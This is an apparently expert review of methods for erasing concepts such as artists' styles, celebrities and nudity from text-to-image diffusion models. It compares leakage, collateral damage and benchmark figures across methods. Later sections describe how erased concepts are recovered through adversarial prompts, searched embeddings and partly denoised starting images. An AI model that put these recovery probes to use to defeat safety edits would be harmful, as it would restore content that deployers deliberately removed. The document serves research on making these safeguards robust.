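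Real names also have components of their own, so the matrix can treat them differently to a limited extent. Embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 entries, so a matrix can satisfy at most 768 independent constraints exactly, and the experiment imposed 1,000.

Edits can also combine to damage a concept that is on neither list. In the earlier three-dimensional example, redirecting Van Gogh to "painting" does not change the vector $(0,0,1)$. Redirecting his contemporary, $(0.6,0,-0.8)$, leaves 0.42 of the third entry of $(0,0,1)$. Redirecting both leaves only 0.17, because $(0,0,1)$ is a combination of the two names' vectors and the edit now sets the output for both.

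### MACE: an adapter for each concept

Lu and colleagues built MACE to remove 100 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They started from the fact that other words in the prompt carry information about the unwanted one. For example, the model could still generate a puppy after they replaced the embedding of "puppy" with the embedding of the end-of-prompt marker.

MACE therefore begins by editing the words around the unwanted phrase, without changing the phrase itself. A closed-form edit like UCE's gives each surrounding word the key and value it would have if the phrase were replaced by a broader or generic one. In "a photo of an airplane", for example, the words around "airplane" get the keys and values they would have around "sky".

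The second stage deals with the phrase itself. For each concept, the original model generates eight images, and a segmentation model marks where the object is. Training then fits a LoRA adapter that weakens the attention to the phrase inside the marked region $M$, by minimising

$$\sum_{i,l}\|A^{\,i}_{t,l}\odot M\|_F^2,$$

where $A^{\,i}_{t,l}$ is the attention map of token $i$ in layer $l$ at step $t$. The training concentrates on fairly late denoising steps. In the early steps, a portrait of Bill Clinton is still a vague outline that could become anyone, and changing those steps would also affect Bill Murray.

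Finally, another least-squares formula merges the hundred adapters into a single matrix, which should give each concept the same output as its own adapter. Averaging the adapters instead does much worse. In a test with 100 celebrities to remove and 100 to keep, a version that averaged the adapters and trained equally on all denoising steps left only 32% of the celebrities to keep recognisable. The full method left 84.6% of them recognisable, down from 93.9% for the unedited model, and the removed celebrities were still recognisable in 4.3% of images.

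MACE lowered the CLIP score for 100 removed artists from 29.6 to 22.6, with an FID of 12.7. The score for the other artists stayed almost the same, at 28.6. UCE and ESD lowered the removed artists' score further, but they also lowered the other artists' score much more than MACE did. Lu and colleagues note that MACE's results decline as the number of removed celebrities rises from 10 to 100, and that this could be a problem for anyone who wants to remove thousands.

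### SPEED: no trade against preserved concepts

UCE minimizes the sum of its two penalties, so it can reduce one by increasing the other. When the preserved outputs are exactly right, a tiny disturbance to them adds only its square to the preservation penalty but lowers the edit penalty in proportion to its size. The minimum therefore usually includes some damage to those outputs, and the damage accumulates as the list of unwanted concepts grows.

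Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, rule out the trade. (They are a different team from the one behind *Editing as Unlearning*.) If the columns of $C_0$ are the preserved embeddings, the change to the matrix must satisfy $\Delta C_0 = 0$. It can then act only on directions at right angles to every preserved concept, and there are

$$d - \text{rank}(C_0)$$

of these, with $d$ the number of entries in an embedding. AlphaEdit does the same in language models. The difficulty is that every independent addition to the preserved list uses up a direction. With 768 of them, no edit is possible at all. An editor can treat weakly used directions as free, but then the preserved concepts start to move again.

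SPEED shortens the list by computing how far an edit without any preservation would move each candidate and keeping only those that would move more than average. It then adds slight variations of the remaining candidates. It also gives exact protection to the marker at the start of each prompt and to the empty prompt, because both are used to generate every image.

The shortening matters more than the constraint. After an edit removing Van Gogh's style, Li and colleagues measured the FID between the edited and unedited models' pictures in four other styles. It averaged 50.4 with the constraint alone and 29.4 with full SPEED. UCE averaged 44.5 on the same styles, so the constraint alone did worse than the method it was meant to improve on.

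They also repeated the test with 100 celebrities on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Method | Removed celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised | CLIP score, ordinary captions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90.2% | 89.7% | 26.5 | – |
| Kumari and colleagues | 42.9% | 58.8% | 14.9 | 2.5 hours |
| UCE | 0.0% | 20.9% | 13.5 | 2 seconds |
| MACE | 4.8% | 80.2% | 24.8 | 29 minutes |
| SPEED | 5.9% | 85.5% | 26.2 | 5 seconds |

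UCE's perfect score in the first column is a sign of failure, because its pictures no longer fit their captions and so won't show a recognisable celebrity of any kind. SPEED and MACE remove celebrities about equally well, but SPEED does less damage and takes a fraction of the time. MACE's scores are close to those Lu and colleagues reported, which lends their results some support because a competitor ran this test.

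### Fifty objects, and some doubtful figures

Deng and colleagues also start from the conflict between edits. Unwanted concepts overlap, so their edits change the same weights in incompatible ways. Their method, ScaPre, uses one matrix, $A$, to penalise the directions in which unwanted concepts overlap. A second, $B$, scores each output of the layer by how well its activity predicts whether the prompt contains an unwanted concept. The new weights solve

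$$BW + WA = V^*C_E^T,$$

where $C_E$ holds the unwanted embeddings and $V^*$ the outputs that should replace theirs. A further step pulls the result back toward the overall structure of the old matrix.

The published equations can't be the whole procedure. Deng and colleagues write that they often set $V^*$ to zero. The right-hand side is then zero too, and the only solution is $W = 0$, which maps every prompt to zero. Applying the further step to this matrix gives another zero matrix.

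Deng and colleagues report strong results for ScaPre on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. After it removed 50 kinds of object in two minutes, a classifier recognised them in 3.9% of images, down from 87.7%, and the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 31.4 to 29.4. UCE reduced recognition to 0.0% for all 50, but its CLIP score fell to 22.2, and they describe its images as collapsed. In another test, they removed ten objects, including two kinds of retriever, and checked whether the model could still produce fifteen that look similar, including a German shepherd. Recognition of the similar objects fell from 86.6% to 76.3% with ScaPre and to 5.6% with UCE.

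The comparisons with other methods need checking before anyone relies on them. Deng and colleagues report that MACE left the ten Imagenette objects recognisable in 78.5% of images. But when Bui and colleagues used MACE to remove five objects at a time, the right name was missing from the classifier's top five guesses for 97.6% of images. In the class-by-class results for the 50 objects, the scores for MACE and Forget-Me-Not, an unrelated fine-tuning method, differ by exactly 1.0 percentage point in 41 classes, which should not happen if the two methods were measured separately. UCE's collapse is better supported, because Lu and colleagues and Li and colleagues also found it.

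### Larger models

The tests with 100 celebrities or 100 artists all used Stable Diffusion 1.4. Lu and colleagues show one example from a faster, distilled model. Li and colleagues show pictures from Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and Stable Diffusion 3, but give no scores for either.

In May 2026, Novello and Tonello tested edits meant to remove Van Gogh's style from SDXL. CLIP still detected the style in 86% of images after editing with UCE and 92% after editing with SPEED. Giving more weight to UCE's editing term ruined the images before it removed the style.

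Their own method, SPACE, adds a penalty on the absolute size of every entry in the matrix, so that it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{UCE}(W) + \lambda\sum_{i,j}|W_{ij}| .$$

Because no formula solves this in one step, SPACE repeats a short cycle up to 1,000 times, which takes less than two minutes in total. Each cycle adjusts the matrix to lower UCE's loss, then moves every entry toward zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero. By the end, 80–90% of the entries are zero. Without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$), the same cycle produces much the same pictures as UCE, so the penalty accounts for the difference between the two methods' results.

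SPACE lowered recognition of Van Gogh's style to 72%, which is better than UCE but still leaves the style in most of the pictures. The same edit lowered recognition of Picasso's style from 100% to 58% and of Warhol's from 98% to 74%, though neither was a target. Novello and Tonello call this the best balance between removal and preservation, which is hard to accept when recognition of Picasso's style fell more than recognition of Van Gogh's. The penalty may have caused this unintended loss, because it shrinks the whole matrix, including parts unrelated to Van Gogh, whereas UCE only relabels the text that enters the old matrix.

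SPACE does better on nudity. With the I2P nudity prompts, SDXL produced 61 images containing nudity. The number fell to 51 with SPEED, 37 with UCE and 16 with SPACE. However, SPACE redirected "nude woman" to "woman with clothes", while UCE kept its usual term, "nudity", because it did worse with the more specific wording. On Juggernaut-XL, a model derived from SDXL, UCE lowered the count from 78 to 55. SPACE lowered it to between 19 and 51, depending on the strength of the penalty. The strongest settings also changed the images for harmless prompts the most.

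## What happens to paraphrases and related concepts?

Removing horses from a model should change the output for every prompt that would produce a horse and leave all other outputs as they were. A closed-form edit instead moves each embedding in proportion to its overlap with the embedding of "horse". "A jockey at the racetrack" doesn't mention a horse but often produces one, and if the prompt's overlap with "horse" is small, the horse stays, which researchers call leakage. "A donkey in a field" should stay the same, but its overlap may be large because donkeys and horses have so much in common. The edit then causes collateral damage by changing the donkey too. Both problems arise because overlap with a concept's name doesn't reliably predict what a prompt will produce. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the synonym and the neighbour had the same overlap.

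### Other ways to refer to the same thing

In *CRCE*, Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) studied coreferences, which are different expressions for the same concept, such as "the first mouse character by Walt Disney" for "Mickey Mouse". They found that distances in CLIP's embedding space often don't match meaning. "Dog" is 0.419 away from "cat" and 0.466 from "pig", but 0.539 from "guide dog". If these embeddings have length one, a distance $r$ corresponds to a dot product of $1 - r^2/2$, so "dog" has an overlap of 0.91 with "cat" and 0.85 with "guide dog". An edit that removed dogs by shifting each concept according to its overlap with "dog" would then move cats further than guide dogs. UCE uses the embedding of a single token, so its exact numbers would differ.

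Xue and colleagues' method, also called CRCE, gets its lists from a language model instead of from distances. For each unwanted concept, the language model writes 15 coreferences and 15 related concepts to keep, and rates how certain it is of each. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{ESD} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c'} C_{c'}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(c') - a(c)\|^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r} C_r\,\|\epsilon_\theta(r) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(r)\|^2 ,$$

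where $a(c)$ is the prediction that ESD trains the network to make for the unwanted name, and $C$ is the certainty, from 0.2 to 1. The first sum gives the coreferences $c'$ the same treatment as the name, and the second keeps the related concepts $r$ as they were. Each training step draws five coreferences and three related concepts at random.

The test covered 20 kinds of object, 15 fictional characters and 15 celebrities, and used some coreferences and related concepts that CRCE had not trained on. A vision-language model judged whether each image showed the concept. These are the results for objects:

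| Method | Object recognised, name used | Object recognised, unseen coreferences | Related concepts recognised, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83.3% | 91.6% | 80.6% |
| ESD-x | 3.3% | 39.9% | 69.9% |
| UCE | 1.3% | 8.4% | 14.6% |
| MACE | 2.1% | 9.1% | 68.8% |
| CRCE | 1.3% | 26.3% | 79.6% |

ESD-x removes the object when the prompt names it, but it leaks through coreferences, which still produce the object 40% of the time. UCE has a low figure for coreferences, but the edited model could hardly generate the related concepts either, so the figure is not evidence of precision. CRCE preserves those concepts best, but about a quarter of the coreferences it wasn't trained on still produce the object, compared with 12.8% of those it was trained on. Training on a list of coreferences therefore helps most with the ones on the list. MACE leaks less than CRCE here but does more collateral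 damage.

Many object coreferences are narrower than the name, such as "Siamese cat" for "cat", so the test partly measures whether removing a category also removes its members. For celebrities, there was little leakage to measure because even the unedited model produced the right person from only 18% of the unseen coreferences.

### Finding the concept in the model's activations

A closed-form edit usually defines a concept with a few short phrases, such as "painting by Van Gogh". Moon, Jun and colleagues argue that the embeddings of such phrases represent the concept badly (*Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, 2026). An embedding stays fixed throughout denoising, but the output of a cross-attention layer (its activation) also depends on the unfinished image, the denoising step and the layer.

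To compare the two, they took six short prompts for each concept and used singular value decomposition, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. They did this separately for the text embeddings and the activations, then trained a simple classifier on each result to tell the concept from others in its category. The classifier that used activations recognised about five times as many longer, more natural prompts for the concept as the one that used text embeddings. However, this measure, called recall, ignores false positives, so a classifier that flagged more prompts of every kind would also score well.

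Their editing method, CASE, runs the short prompts from ten random starting points for ten denoising steps each. It records the activations in all 16 cross-attention layers and averages them over the image. In each layer, the main directions for the unwanted concept define a projector $P_F$, a matrix that keeps only the part of a vector lying in those directions. The preserved concepts define $P_R$ in the same way. The edit is

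$$W = E\,W_{old}, \qquad E = I - P_F(I - P_R).$$

$E$ sets aside the part of a vector that lies in the preserved concepts' directions, then subtracts the remainder's overlap with the unwanted concept. A vector that lies entirely in the preserved directions therefore doesn't change.

UCE's edit, $W_{old}M$, changes the text's embedding before it reaches the old matrix, while CASE changes the old matrix's output. This helps CASE with paraphrases, because an expression that has little overlap with the concept's name may still produce values in the same directions, and CASE removes those directions whatever the wording. Applying $E$ to the values also makes sense mathematically, because an activation is a weighted sum of values and $E$ is linear. I see less justification for applying the same $E$ to the keys, since the directions come from values alone. CASE also has no safe target, so the model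 draws something from whatever remains after the concept's directions are removed.

Moon and colleagues tested ten concepts in four categories on Stable Diffusion 1.5: three artists, three fictional characters, three celebrities and nudity. For each concept, they used 10,000 differently worded prompts and measured preservation on the nine other concepts in its category. CURE is an earlier closed-form method that removes directions found in text embeddings. Each cell gives how often a detector found the unwanted concept, then how often it found the concepts to keep.

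| Category | Unedited | UCE | CURE | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' styles | 65.5% / 63.6% | 37.2% / 14.0% | 42.7% / 58.7% | 20.7% / 60.1% |
| Characters | 85.5% / 66.3% | 1.1% / 48.2% | 46.3% / 58.3% | 7.7% / 59.8% |
| Celebrities | 68.5% / 62.1% | 0.2% / 47.4% | 48.2% / 58.9% | 10.2% / 60.7% |
| Nudity | 37.7% / 60.9% | 19.6% / 57.1% | 26.3% / 57.4% | 1.6% / 40.2% |

CASE beat CURE at both removal and preservation in the first three categories. UCE removed characters and celebrities more thoroughly than CASE, but CASE preserved other concepts better in those categories. Unlike the other edits, CASE's nudity edit used 50 natural prompts and no preserved concepts, and it damaged nearby concepts more than UCE or CURE did.

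When Moon and colleagues removed Pikachu with 6 to 50 natural prompts, adding prompts strengthened the edit based on text embeddings but harmed the other characters. The activation-based edit was already strong with a few prompts, and it preserved the other characters better as they added more. On SDXL and Flux, the text-based edit barely reduced the unwanted characters over much of the range of settings they tried, which fits Novello and Tonello's finding that closed-form edits are weak on SDXL.

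### Why Imagenette misses damage to neighbours

Imagenette has no closely related classes, so a good score on the nine classes that weren't removed can't rule out damage to similar concepts. Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, tested several methods on Imagenette and on classes that are much more alike. They removed three dog breeds, three flowers and three birds, one at a time, and checked the five classes most similar to each. The table gives averages over their results. SPM and Receler add small trained modules to the model, and FADE is Thakral and colleagues' own method.

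| Method | Imagenette: other classes recognised | Close neighbours recognised | Removed breed or species gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 66% | 21% | 100% |
| Receler | 64% | 2% | 100% |
| Kumari and colleagues | 85% | 69% | 63% |
| SPM | 82% | 78% | 70% |
| UCE | – | 45% | 99% |
| FADE | 87% | 93% | 100% |

ESD and Receler look about equally harmful on Imagenette, but on close neighbours ESD leaves one image in five recognisable and Receler almost none. UCE also does much worse on close neighbours than its Imagenette scores suggest. It did worst with birds, where it left only 37% of the neighbours' images recognisable. SPM and Kumari and colleagues' method preserve more, but they often fail to remove the unwanted concept.

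FADE finds the unwanted concept's neighbours by generating images of many candidate classes and comparing their average features. It then trains a LoRA adapter with three losses. The first pulls the prediction for the unwanted concept toward the prediction for a neutral "null" concept. The second keeps the predictions for the neighbours unchanged. The third makes the prediction for the unwanted concept closer to those for the neighbours than to the original prediction, so the neighbours also act as partial safe targets.

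Its scores call for some caution because the method selects the five neighbours it protects by the same procedure that selects the five in the test, while the competing methods ran with their standard settings. In an experiment on the Welsh springer spaniel, leaving out the loss that protects the neighbours lowered their recognition from 92.6% to 80.2% and successful removal from 99.6% to 25.4%. Most of the resulting drop in the combined score therefore came from failed removal, although Thakral and colleagues present it as evidence that this loss preserves neighbours.

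FADE also scored much lower with people than with the classifiers. Forty participants judged images for both removal and preservation, and FADE's combined score (the harmonic mean of the two) was 59, compared with 49 for Kumari and colleagues' method. Its scores from the classifiers were at least 94 for every breed and species.

### Removing only what the neighbours lack

FADE needs training for each concept. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, try to protect related concepts with a formula instead. Their method, CARE, changes the values in cross-attention while the model generates an image and leaves the weights alone. It builds on AdaVD, which records the value $t$ that the unwanted concept produces. AdaVD then subtracts the component along $t$ from each value in the prompt, and a gate switches the subtraction off for values that don't resemble $t$. But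 $t$ also contains features that other concepts need. The value for Bruce Lee, for example, presumably includes features that all faces share.

CARE therefore subtracts along a different direction,

$$d = \Big(\frac{1}{M}B^TB + \beta I\Big)^{-1} t ,$$

where the rows of $B$ are the values of $M$ concepts to keep and $\beta$ is a positive number. The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that lie where the kept concepts have large values. With a very large $\beta$, the direction returns to $t$ and CARE becomes AdaVD.

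The vectors from the earlier example show the effect, if we treat them as values and assume a fully open gate. Let $t = (1,0,0)$ be Van Gogh, let the only kept concept be his contemporary at $(0.6,0,-0.8)$, and take $\beta = 0.2$. Then $d$ points along $(0.7, 0, 0.4)$. CARE subtracts a vector of length 0.12 from the contemporary, compared with 0.6 for AdaVD. AdaVD would remove Van Gogh completely, while CARE leaves $(0.25, 0, -0.43)$. This remainder is half the original length and points almost exactly toward the contemporary, so it is mostly what the unwanted concept shares with the concept to keep.

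On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this often worked better than AdaVD in both respects. Removing Bruce Lee lowered the CLIP score for his name from 30.8 to 18.4, while AdaVD lowered it to 20.7. The FID for images of Tom Cruise was 5.9, compared with 13.1 for AdaVD. Results were weaker when concepts were harder to separate. When Upman and colleagues removed Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, the CLIP score for Mickey fell from 26.6 to 22.6, while AdaVD lowered it to 19.9. They took the figures for other methods from AdaVD's evaluation, which did not include UCE.

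How well CARE removes a concept depends heavily on $\beta$. At 0.05 and 0.1, CARE left the score for Bruce Lee at about 30, so it had hardly removed him, but at 0.2 the score dropped to 17.2. The choice of kept concepts also matters. A list of people closely related to Bruce Lee raised his score to 22.9, because it protected part of what the edit was supposed to remove. That list also preserved Tom Cruise less well than an unrelated list that avoided the target and the test concepts. This is a problem for editors, who would most want to protect closely related concepts.

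### Does a limit apply to every method?

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that no method can fully avoid this conflict. For each prompt $p$, they take the average activation $\Phi(p)$ at one cross-attention layer and one denoising step. The region of "horse" is the set of activations from all prompts that produce a horse. They expand every region by a radius $\rho$ and define the entanglement $\kappa$ as the share of the horse region's volume that overlaps with the regions of other concepts. It ranges from 0, when there is no overlap, to 1, when other concepts cover the whole region.

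Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest probability with which any prompt may still produce a horse after the edit, and let $\gamma$ be the average distance by which the edit may move the activations of prompts for other concepts. The limit is

$$\gamma \ge \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L} .$$

The constant $L$ comes from the smoothness assumption that moving an activation by a distance $r$ changes the probability of generating a horse by at most $Lr$. After the edit, a prompt that always produced a horse must do so with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so the edit has to move its activation by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. A share $\kappa$ of the horse region also belongs to other concepts, so by this argument the edit moves their prompts just as far. Wang and colleagues estimated $L$ at about 0.174, which gives a minimum distance of 5.5 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The six methods they checked moved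 horse prompts by roughly 6 to 16.

The step from horses to other concepts needs two further assumptions, and both are doubtful. The first is that at least a share $\kappa$ of the prompts for all other concepts, over which $\gamma$ is averaged, fall in the overlap. But $\kappa$ is a share of the horse region, not of those prompts. For horses, the estimated $\kappa$ is 0.81 and comes from seven neighbours, such as the pony and the donkey. These seven make up 11% of the other 64 concepts in Wang and colleagues' 65-concept test vocabulary. Even if every prompt for them fell in the overlap, the share would be 11%, not 81%. The assumption would be more plausible if $\gamma$ covered only the neighbours.

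The second assumption is that an edit which moves a horse prompt also moves any donkey prompt with a nearby activation. Smoothness alone doesn't imply this. If a donkey prompt lies within $\rho$ of a prompt that always produces horses, smoothness says that the donkey prompt itself produces a horse with probability at least $1-L\rho$. The edit must then move it by at least

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L} - \rho ,$$

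which is positive only if $1-L\rho$ is greater than $\varepsilon$. The guaranteed change therefore affects only "donkey" prompts that already produced horses more often than the edit allows. A prompt that reliably produces donkeys and nothing else need not move at all. To get the full limit, Wang and colleagues assume that the displacement varies continuously from one activation to the next.

That is reasonable for edits that act smoothly on everything passing through a layer, such as UCE and CASE. It is much less reasonable for a method that can respond differently to two prompts with similar activations. The hypernetwork in UnHype reads the prompt and could, in principle, make a large change for "horse" and none for "donkey". A perfect image filter would go further, replacing every horse and leaving every donkey alone. Nobody has a perfect filter, but the mathematics doesn't rule one out.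 So I don't think Wang and colleagues are right that the limit applies to every mechanism.

Even where the bound applies, it sets a minimum on how far activations move, not on how many donkeys disappear from the model's pictures. The smoothness assumption only limits how much a movement can change a picture, so activations could move without changing the picture at all.

### Thirteen methods compared

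The experiments are useful whether or not one accepts the theorem. Wang and colleagues used thirteen methods to remove dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. To test leakage, they built prompts without naming the concept, using words that often accompany it in image captions, such as "jockey" and "saddle" for horses. The table shows six of the methods. RECE extends UCE. AdvUnlearn and STEREO train against adversarial prompts, while SEOT and SLD act during generation. The last column gives values relative to the unedited model.

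| Method | Recognised, name used | Recognised, name left out | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% | 58.7% | 100% |
| UCE | 19.4% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 17.4% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SLD | 0.4% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| RECE | 0.6% | 3.0% | 56.1% |
| STEREO | 0.2% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

None of the thirteen methods both removed the named concept from more than 90% of images and kept more than 80% of its neighbours. FADE did both in Thakral and colleagues' test, but that test used other concepts and had no prompts that leave out the name, so FADE isn't a clear exception. In the table, SLD leaks less than STEREO and keeps three times as many neighbours, which shows that much of the damage is avoidable.

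UCE's results vary widely between tests. It kept 89% of the neighbours here, with the empty prompt as its safe target and no preserved concepts. After UCE, Thakral and colleagues could recognise 45% of the neighbours' images, and Xue and colleagues could recognise 15% of the related concepts' images. The tests used different concepts and classifiers, and may well have used different edit settings, so a single figure for UCE's damage to related concepts means little without those details.

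Entanglement seems to matter, though less than the choice of method. STEREO kept 32% of the neighbours of "castle" (estimated entanglement $\kappa$ = 0.27) but 2% of those of "dog" ($\kappa$ = 0.89). Across five more concepts and four methods, the average share of neighbours kept fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as $\kappa$ rose from 0.37 to 0.83. The estimate also varies widely with the denoising step. For "castle" it is 0.77 at step 10 of 50 and 0.27 halfway through, although the ranking of the concepts changes little.

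Removing a concept may damage neighbouring concepts even when the text encoder separates them from the target. Wang and colleagues found no measurable overlap between their five targets and other concepts in the embeddings from T5, a text encoder that Flux uses. Yet when they used ESD to remove dogs, cats and castles from Flux, the model kept only 36–41% of neighbouring concepts, compared with 95–99% of unrelated ones.

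## Does the edited model still contain the concept?

UCE doesn't change the layers that turn the signal for "church" into steeples and arched windows, so whatever those layers stored about churches is still there. It is an open question how much intervention it takes to make the edited model draw churches again. If it drew them only when given one exact vector, and no text encoder could produce that vector, the concept would be gone for most practical purposes.

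Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, were the first to claim that edits of this kind remap a concept to new embeddings instead of removing it. In models edited with UCE, their search over input embeddings raised recognition of ten objects from 2.9% to 59.4%.

The most detailed follow-up comes from Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* Two members of the team, Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, also developed UCE. (The Lu who led the work on MACE is someone else.)

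### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues propose two ways a model can stop producing a concept. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with how the prompt steers the image, so the model draws something else. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes less likely to produce images of the concept even without a prompt, and possibly can't make them at all.

Bayes' rule, which also underlies ESD, makes the difference clearer. The probability of an image $x$ given a prompt $c$ splits into two factors:

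$$P(x\mid c) \propto P(x)\,P(c\mid x).$$

$P(x)$ is how likely the model is to make the image with no prompt, and $P(c\mid x)$ is how well the image fits the prompt. In classifier-free guidance, the prediction for the empty prompt, $\epsilon(\varnothing)$, corresponds to $P(x)$, and the difference $\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(\varnothing)$ corresponds to $P(c\mid x)$. Avoidance changes the $P(c\mid x)$ term, while destruction changes the $P(x)$ term.

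Suppose an edit redirects "church" to the empty prompt. The difference between the model's predictions for the two is then zero, so the sampler follows $\epsilon(\varnothing)$ and produces an unprompted picture, which might be a landscape, a face or occasionally a church. The edit doesn't make churches any rarer among these pictures. A destructive edit would change $\epsilon(\varnothing)$ itself, so that a half-formed church no longer developed into a finished one.

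A classifier that only checks images generated for the prompt "church" can't distinguish a model that has lost the concept from one that merely avoids drawing it. Given another input, or a starting point closer to a church, the model should draw a church only if it still contains the concept.

### Seven methods under the same probes

Lu and colleagues used seven methods to edit Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove ten objects, nine of them from Imagenette, and three styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol), with one concept per edited model. They generated more than 100,000 images. Five of the methods were UCE, RECE, STEREO and both versions of ESD. The other two were gradient ascent, which maximises the training loss on pictures of the concept, and Task Vector, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on the concept and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. For UCE, the safe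 target was the empty prompt.

Some probes used an optimiser to search for an input, either text (an adversarial prompt) or an embedding that matches no real word. In others, the unedited model ran the first 5 or 10 of the 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier's top prediction was the removed object. The last column gives the same measure for objects that the edit should not have affected. The unedited model scores 78.0%.

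| Method | Named prompt | Adversarial prompt | Searched embedding | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
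| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

After a UCE edit, the object's name almost never produces the object, but an embedding found by search produces it nearly as often as the name did before the edit. The three-dimensional example left open whether the text encoder could produce an input that restores the old output. It can evidently produce one that is close enough, since the embedding takes the place of a word and passes through the encoder like any other. Searching over real text is much more restricted, and adversarial prompts brought the object back in only about a quarter of the images.

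One test that requires no search gives the edited model the concept's ordinary name and a still mostly noisy image started by the unedited model. UCE's model finished the image as the unwanted object 42.7% of the time when the unedited model had done a tenth of the steps, and 62.1% of the time when it had done a fifth. We would expect this from avoidance, because the edited model treats the name as an empty prompt and so continues with whatever the noisy image already suggests. A more specific safe target, such as "a sky", would pull the image toward something else and might well give lower figures.

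The difference between the two versions of ESD is also consistent with this. A searched embedding recovered the object about half as often with ESD-u, which trains the layers that contribute more to forming the image, as with ESD-x. When the unedited model started the picture, giving it five extra steps raised recognition by 17 percentage points for ESD-x but only 4 for ESD-u.

Gradient ascent, STEREO and Task Vector resist most of these probes, but they also damage other concepts. Recognition of the other objects falls to about 52% with gradient ascent and STEREO. None of the ten objects is closely related to another, so the damage to closely related concepts is probably worse.

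A general decline in drawing ability explains only a small part of gradient ascent's resistance. If the edit had just made the model worse at drawing everything, a searched embedding should still have recovered the object in roughly half the images, but it did so in 0.6%. The case is less clear for STEREO, whose model finished 21.2% of the pictures as the unwanted object after ten steps, or 40% of its rate for other objects. The same ratio is 83% for UCE and 6% for gradient ascent.

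Lu and colleagues also looked for the two mechanisms by prompting the models with the concept's name at successive stages of the edit and comparing the images. Under gradient ascent and Task Vector, the concept degraded gradually and turned into something similar. Under ESD, the change was more abrupt and the replacements were more varied, much like images generated without a prompt. These are visual judgments rather than measurements, but they agree with the table.

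They conclude from this that most existing methods rely on avoidance, but they say the division isn't absolute, and the table supports this. RECE looks robust when tested only with adversarial prompts, but almost as weak as ESD-x when tested by searching for an embedding. The probe that was best on average also didn't always work best. For "church", random noise sometimes recovered the object when both kinds of search had failed.

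Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *M-ErasureBench*. UCE's model drew the unwanted object in 18.5% of images for ordinary prompts. Inputs other than text brought concepts back in more than 90% of images when the tester had the edited weights and the method had used no adversarial training.

### How much does the probe supply?

If a probe itself supplies information about what a church looks like, a picture of a church is only weak evidence that the edited model has kept the concept. Probes differ a good deal in how much of this information they supply.

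Inpainting is the plainest case. Lu and colleagues took pictures of the unwanted object, blanked out a square in the middle and had the edited models fill it in. The classifier recognised the object in 69.1% of UCE's pictures, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model. But the square covered only 19% of the picture, and the classifier also saw the part left visible. Gradient ascent scored 61.7% on this probe but no more than 6.5% on any probe in the table. In most of these successes, the classifier is therefore recognising the part of the object that was never blanked out.

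The CLIP scores are more informative because Lu and colleagues computed them on the filled-in square alone. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9 and STEREO 22.7. UCE scored highest of the seven methods, so its model added something that looked like the object. However, the spread between images was around three points, and the differences between most methods were smaller than that.

In the finishing test, the unedited model supplies the first steps, which settle the rough layout of the picture and so give the edited model a head start. That start doesn't determine the result, because gradient ascent's model received starts of the same kind and finished only 3.2% of them as the object. But gradient ascent isn't a neutral comparison, because it may have trained the model to steer away from anything that begins to look like a church, which a model that had never seen one wouldn't do. A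 more useful comparison would be between UCE's model and the unedited model finishing the same pictures on an empty prompt. If the two did equally well, the edit would have changed only the meaning of the name.

Lu and colleagues also trained a small classifier to recognise the concept in partly denoised images, and used it to steer each denoising step toward that concept. They report that this revealed traces of the concept even in models that had resisted other probes. This is weak evidence that the edited model still contains the concept, because the classifier may have supplied the missing knowledge. For example, a classifier trained on pictures of churches might guide a network that can draw stone walls, roofs and pointed windows to produce a church, even if the network has no concept of one.

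Added noise contains no information about churches, so in principle it is the fairest of the probes. Random disturbances during denoising may move the image off the path that the edit prescribes. With added noise, the concept appeared in 21.9% of UCE's images. However, standard samplers that already include some randomness gave 16.9% and 18.3%, so the extra noise added only about four or five percentage points. (These averages seem to include the styles, so they aren't directly comparable with the 4.4% for named prompts.) The noise probe also made 24 images per prompt and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept, which would raise the rate even without extra noise. The accompanying rise in UCE's CLIP score, from 26.8 to 30.7, is even weaker evidence, because CLIP had selected the images.

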